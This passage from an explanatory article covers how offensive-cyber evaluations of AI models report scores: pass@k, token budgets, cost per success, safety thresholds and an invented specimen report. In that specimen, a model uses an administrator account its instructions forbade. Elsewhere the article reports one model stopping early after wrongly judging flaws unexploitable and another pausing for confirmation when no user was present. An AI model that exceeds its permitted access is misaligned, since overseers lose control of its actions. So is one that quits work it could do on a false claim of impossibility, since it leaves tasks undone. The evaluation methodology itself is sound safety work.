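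The formula is unreliable at a perfect score, where it would put the single-run rate at 100% too. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is based on the best of five runs on each of 41 flaws. A model that fully exploited each flaw in only half its runs would still score 100% about a quarter of the time.

No formula in *k* can convert a score with safeguards on into one with safeguards off, or a result on The Last Ones into a result on Zero Energy. Scores obtained under different token limits or with different feedback cannot be converted either, unless the evaluator publishes a curve or a matching set of runs.

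Combined scores from different systems can also look like a pass@k. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds, with scores between 7.2% and 9.4%. The model solved 18.4% of the tasks in at least one scaffold. That combined score isn't GPT-4.1's pass@4 in any scaffold, because each scaffold led the model to solve different tasks. Four runs in the best scaffold might have scored higher or lower.

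### How changes between generations distort progress

Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench show how comparing scores from different measures could exaggerate or hide progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and Astra, the newer model, had 59%. OpenAI's system card reports that Sol solved 6 of 10 scenarios at least once and Astra solved 9 of 10. The improvement is about 30 points on either measure. If a report compared Sol's average with Astra's share of scenarios solved at least once, the improvement would seem to be 63 points. If it compared Sol's share with Astra's average, there would seem to be no improvement (60% and 59%).

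Changing the time or token limit can have similar effects. With six hours instead of two on ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 successes to 16, while the newer Mythos Preview went from 127 to 204. Giving only Mythos Preview six hours would overstate the difference at two hours, and giving both models two hours would miss much of what Mythos Preview could do. The limit also matters when comparing models from the same period. Citing Anthropic's results, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six.

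Older models sometimes had token limits that made success impossible. On the cyber range The Last Ones, AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 10 million tokens per run, and no model has completed the range with fewer than 30 million. Both models would almost certainly have failed with 100 million too, but runs limited to 10 million can't confirm that.

Reasoning effort can reverse a ranking. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, with the same limit of 100 turns, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.7% without extended reasoning and 19.3% with it. GPT-5 therefore looks much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 when both use their lower reasoning setting, and slightly better when both use their higher one.

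A newer model can also score lower because it gives up sooner. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. A scaffold that prompted it to continue might have changed the ranking. In CyberGym, o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to reply, so its score of 2.5% partly reflects a poor fit with the scaffold.

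Sometimes the scoring changes rather than the allowance. OpenAI adjusted its ExploitBench measure after publishing the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, which slightly raised scores. It also replaced the public checker for SEC-bench Pro after finding that it didn't reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. For these tests, Sol's results in the Astra system card are a better baseline than those in Sol's own card.

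Finally, a model's name may not identify which version an evaluator tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to people discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Many early comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed that difference, although Astra has now reached the maximum on ExploitBench.

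### Questions to ask of a published score

1. **Which model was it exactly?** The answer should include the version, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on.

2. **Which tasks did the model get, and how much did it know at the start?** On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% with only the source code, 9.4% with a description of the flaw as well, and 17.1% when it also had a crash report and the patch.

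3. **How many runs did each task get, and does the score average them or credit the best one?**

4. **What could end a run, and how many failures ended that way?** GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so the two-hour limit may have cost GPT-5.5 more.

5. **What did the model learn after a wrong answer, and could it submit again?**

6. **Are any runs missing?** "Every completed run" on Zero Energy leaves open how many runs the models started and why some might not have finished.

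7. **Is the figure typical or the best?** The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time on Zero Energy as just over five hours, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter time may come from a single fast run.

8. **Did the older score in the comparison use the same scaffold, checker and scoring rule?** If not, look for a report in which one evaluator tested both models in the same way.

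## Reporting results under more than one allowance

Published scores would be easier to compare if evaluators reported more of the results they already have. Ten runs of a task give both a pass@1 and a pass@5, and a run with a high token limit gives a score for every lower limit. The choice of which results to put first depends on the decision the reader has to make.

### Matching the measure to the decision

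| Decision | Measure to put first | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model break into a live system that allows one try? | pass@1, after any practice on a copy | What an attacker would spend on one operation |
| What could a well-funded attacker do with a private copy? | pass@k, or the whole success curve | As high as the evaluator can afford |
| What could people with little money do? | pass@1, and pass@k for a small *k* | A few dollars |
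| Can a company rely on a defensive tool? | The share of tasks solved in every run | What the tool will have in daily use |
| Is a new model better than the last one? | The same measure for both | The same range for both |

The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It similarly suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. In a test of attack skills, the worst case for the public is the model's best performance, so pass@k belongs with the worst-case statistics.

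Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that an attacker can't. In their own comparison, they measured improvement by pass@k for the first kind and pass@1 for the second. A single score would have hidden the difference, because the cheapest methods they tested mostly depended on retrying.

A low-budget score is useful in its own right. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-budget end of a success curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low-budget end shows how accessible the capability is to everyone else. But someone with only $5 to spend may also lack the evaluator's scaffold and the skill to build one, so even the low-budget score can overstate what a novice could do.

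For a defensive tool, the last few percentage points of reliability matter most. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, and describes a scale that reflects this, −log₁₀(1 − *p*), known as the number of nines. Tools that are right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time score 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With 10,000 alerts a month, they would make 1,000, 100 and 10 mistakes.

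### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can sound reassuring even when success is cheap. It proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and 5% of runs succeed, a success costs $200 on average.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

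| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. That seems right for an attacker who can keep trying, but much less so for one who gets a single try with a more than 95% chance of failing.

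The second challenge also shows how much the limit on a run affects the cost per success. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while many failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run had cost about $7.15 and the attacker had stopped all runs at that amount, each success would have cost about $172 instead of $965, but the attacker would need to know in advance where to stop.

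As the limit rises, cost per success tends to fall and then rise again, because hardly any run has time to succeed under a very low limit, and most of the extra money under a very high one goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this U shape on their difficult challenges. The table shows an invented example in which an evaluator makes 100 runs of one task and each success comes just as the run reaches the limit in its row.

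| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 8 | $497 | $62 |
| $10 | 20 | $957 | $48 |
| $20 | 24 | $1,757 | $73 |
| $40 | 25 | $3,277 | $131 |

An attacker who wants cheap successes would stop each run at $10, but an evaluator who did the same would report a success rate of 20% and miss the five successes that needed longer runs.

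### What cost per success leaves out

The $200 in the first example is an average. An attacker who spends exactly that much gets 20 runs and has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 runs, or $590.

The estimate can also be very uncertain, because it often depends on a handful of successes. One success in 24 runs would give a success rate of 4.16%. The exact 95% interval for that result is 0.1% to 21%, so at $40.18 a run, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

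The cost per success is undefined if the model never succeeds. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for a series of failures, the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent, so a few hundred dollars of failed attempts rules out only a low cost per success.

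Human time can cost more than the model. Suppose someone paid $100 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking the result of each run. A $10 run then costs $35, and the cost per success rises from $200 to $700. This added cost nearly disappears when a program can test the exploit. METR advises counting every expense, including the cost of running experiments.

Getting caught is harder to price. Suppose 5% of an attacker's runs succeed, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the operation. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

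0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%.

The attacker will probably be shut out first, no matter how much money is left. Irregular accepts this limitation and recommends its measure mainly for attackers who aim at many targets and can tolerate failing at most of them.

A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year because prices change, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts beside the dollar figures or repeating the test regularly. Attackers may also have better or worse tools than the evaluator, and Irregular recommends including a margin for this in any risk estimate.

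Finally, a model's cost is more informative when compared with the price of the alternative. METR describes a related measure by Erol and colleagues that uses the cheapest way to solve each task, whether that is a model or a human expert. If an expert would do the work for $300, a model that costs $965 does not save money. It may still help someone who could not find such an expert or persuade one to do the work.

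### What researchers and governments recommend

McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations. Evaluators should report performance over a range of token budgets. They should treat the rules on submissions, feedback and dividing the budget as part of the test, and justify those rules by the kind of user or attacker they have in mind. When they track progress or check a model against a safety threshold, they should compare models under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets.

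They also suggest separating three kinds of improvement: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. These affect security differently. A model that solves new tasks gives attackers an ability they didn't have, while one that uses fewer tokens makes an existing ability cheaper to use.

Wei and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They want evaluators, at a minimum, to raise both the number of runs and the number of turns until the score levels off, and to show that it has.

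This would prevent many misleading low scores, but it is not always possible, since AISI's capture-the-flag scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A score that has levelled off under one method may rise again under another. An evaluator who runs out of money before the score levels off can instead report how fast it was still rising at the limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops letting a model solve new tasks.

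Official guidance is more general. In the US, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and says adopting them is voluntary. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and tells evaluators to state how they combined repeated runs, give a measure of uncertainty and keep full logs. It also considers it best practice to write down and approve the experiments and a draft report before testing begins. Without this step, an evaluator reporting several scores could choose the headline score after seeing which one looked best.

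The network formally excludes tests of agents from its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. Its starting point for dividing a test set transfers badly to these tests. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the setup and only 20–30% for the final score, which would leave 8 to 12 of 40 security tasks for the score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. It leaves the number of runs to the evaluator's judgement and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

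Guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes closest to addressing repeated attempts. It asks evaluators to explain the situation a result applies to, such as a single trial or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. It also asks them to disclose any relationship with the model's developer and to withhold details that could help attackers. A security evaluator can usually explain the situation without revealing such details by publishing the number of successes on each task with only a general description of the task.

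### The case for a single headline number

There are good reasons to report only one number. Long runs are expensive, and an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more by adding tasks than by raising token limits. A fixed allowance lets readers compare many models quickly. A single score is also easier to understand and harder to quote selectively. When a report gives several results, a developer can quote the lowest and a newspaper can quote the highest. Even Irregular says that success rates suit general communication about models.

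An evaluator who has paid for long runs can calculate the other scores from the same logs, so the objection about cost is only partly right.

A fixed allowance makes scores comparable only under that allowance. A low limit, for instance, can hide much of a newer model's lead. METR's notes on measuring ability sensibly suggest checking how much the score changes with spending. If it barely changes, a single number at a reasonable budget is enough. If it rises steeply, the measure has to account for that.

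The best way to keep the results legible is to keep the headline and state the allowance in the same sentence. "The model solved 42% of tasks in a single run of up to 50 million tokens, and 24% with a tenth of that budget" is short enough for a summary. The evaluator should choose the allowances for this headline beforehand and use the same ones for every model. ISED warns that rigid standards can encourage developers to optimise for them, which is another reason to publish the other results below the headline.

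### Safety thresholds and rare or expensive successes

Developers' safety frameworks usually define capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. These thresholds are hard to apply when the model shows the capability in only one run out of a hundred, or only when a run costs thousands of dollars.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes that developers update these frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation. Slides for Brown's 2026 lecture in the Stanford course CS224R compare the budgets of typical safety evaluations, under $100, with the $10 million that a determined state could easily spend. AISI gives a less extreme example, in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, perhaps crossing a threshold.

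Rare successes and expensive successes pose different risks, as two invented models show.

| | Model A: 1% of runs succeed, at $10 a run | Model B: 50% of runs succeed, at $5,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of success with $1,000 and a resettable target | 63% | 0% |
| Chance of success with $10,000 and a resettable target | Over 99% | 75% |
| Chance of success in one try at a live target | 1% | 50% |

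Model A is more dangerous when an attacker has $1,000 and a copy of the target, while Model B is more dangerous to a live system that allows one try. A threshold based only on pass@1 would not reflect the first danger, and one based only on cost per success would understate the second.

A threshold that counted any success, however much it cost, would be no better, because even a weak model might eventually get lucky. A more useful threshold would specify how much money an attacker has, whether they can retry, and what chance of success would be unacceptable. For example, a model could cross the threshold if it gave someone with $10,000 and a private copy of the target at least an even chance of producing a working exploit, as both models in the table would.

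One confirmed success should be enough to show that a capability exists. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task only if it solves the task in at least two of five runs. This rule sensibly filters out luck when the aim is to study progress, but a model that solves a task in 20% of runs would pass only 26% of the time. For a safety decision, the evaluator should replay the one success on a clean target to confirm it was real, then run the task more times to find out how rare success is.

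Failing to find the capability is only limited evidence that the model lacks it. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 1,000 runs at $10 each. To say with 95% confidence that this attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 28,500 runs without a success, which would cost $285,000 for a single task. Few evaluators will do this. The rest can say only that the model didn't succeed for the amount they spent, and the developer has to decide what to do without knowing whether the model is below the threshold.

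In his slides, Brown suggests projecting results to higher budgets, which is helpful for a modest extension. AISI saw steady gains per doubling between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, so it is reasonable to project one or two more. Going from $100 to $10 million takes nearly 17 doublings, and nobody knows whether the trend would last. Brown also acknowledges that the only way to be sure what a model can do after a month is to run it for a month.

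Falling prices are a reason to leave a margin. If costs fell tenfold in a year, as in Irregular's illustration, Model B's successes would cost $1,000 each, possibly while the model was still in use. A developer that controls access can repeat the evaluation as prices fall and tighten its safeguards if needed. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't withdraw them later, so it should judge the model by the prices it expects over the following years.

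### A specimen report

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model five security tasks and makes ten runs of each.

| Setting | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often this version of the model solves these five tasks when it can start again on a clean target |
| Runs | Ten per task, a number fixed in advance, with no notes carried over |
| Feedback | Up to three submissions per run; the checker replies "correct" or "incorrect" |
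| Token limit | 50 million per run, or $10 at list price; the results for 5 million come from the same runs |
| Conditions | Developer's safeguards off, no internet access, no active defenders |
| Disqualified runs | One on task E, in which the model used an administrator account that its instructions had ruled out; counted as a failure |
| Relationship with developer | The developer provided free access and had no say over the report |

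The results for each task are:

| Task | Successes at 5 million | Successes at 50 million | pass@5 at 50 million | Cost per success at 5 million | Cost per success at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Web application | 9 | 10 | 100% | $0.61 | $0.60 |
| B: Reverse engineering | 2 | 7 | 100% | $4.80 | $7.14 |
| C: Exploit for a simple flaw | 1 | 3 | 92% | $9.80 | $26.67 |
| D: Exploit for a well-protected program | 0 | 1 | 50% | No success for $10 | $98.00 |
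| E: Small network | 0 | 0 | 0% | No success for $10 | No success for $96 |

Overall, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| pass@1 | 24% (19% to 35%) | 42% (34% to 52%) |
| pass@5 | 46% (34% to 67%) | 68% (55% to 83%) |
| Tasks solved in all ten runs | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total cost | $44.90 | $330.00 |
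| Cost per success | $3.74 | $15.71 |

The intervals are approximate and apply to new runs of the same five tasks, which are too few to support a claim about other tasks. They come from a Bayesian calculation with the Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral assumption about each task's success rate.

Nineteen of the 21 successes came within 25 million tokens, and the other two came later. Pass@1 was therefore still rising at the limit, by about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 42% is a lower bound. The overall cost per success is lower at 5 million tokens mainly because nine of the 12 successes within that allowance were on the easiest task.

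Counting the disqualified run as a success would raise pass@1 to 44% and pass@5 to 78%. Discarding it would change neither score. The costs exclude the 11 hours the evaluator's staff spent checking the 22 apparent successes.

Someone who could retry freely against a private copy would probably solve tasks A, B and C for less than $30 each on average, but one success on task D is too few to estimate its cost reliably. The model may still be able to solve task E despite failing ten times. These results don't measure how the model would do against a network whose defenders react.
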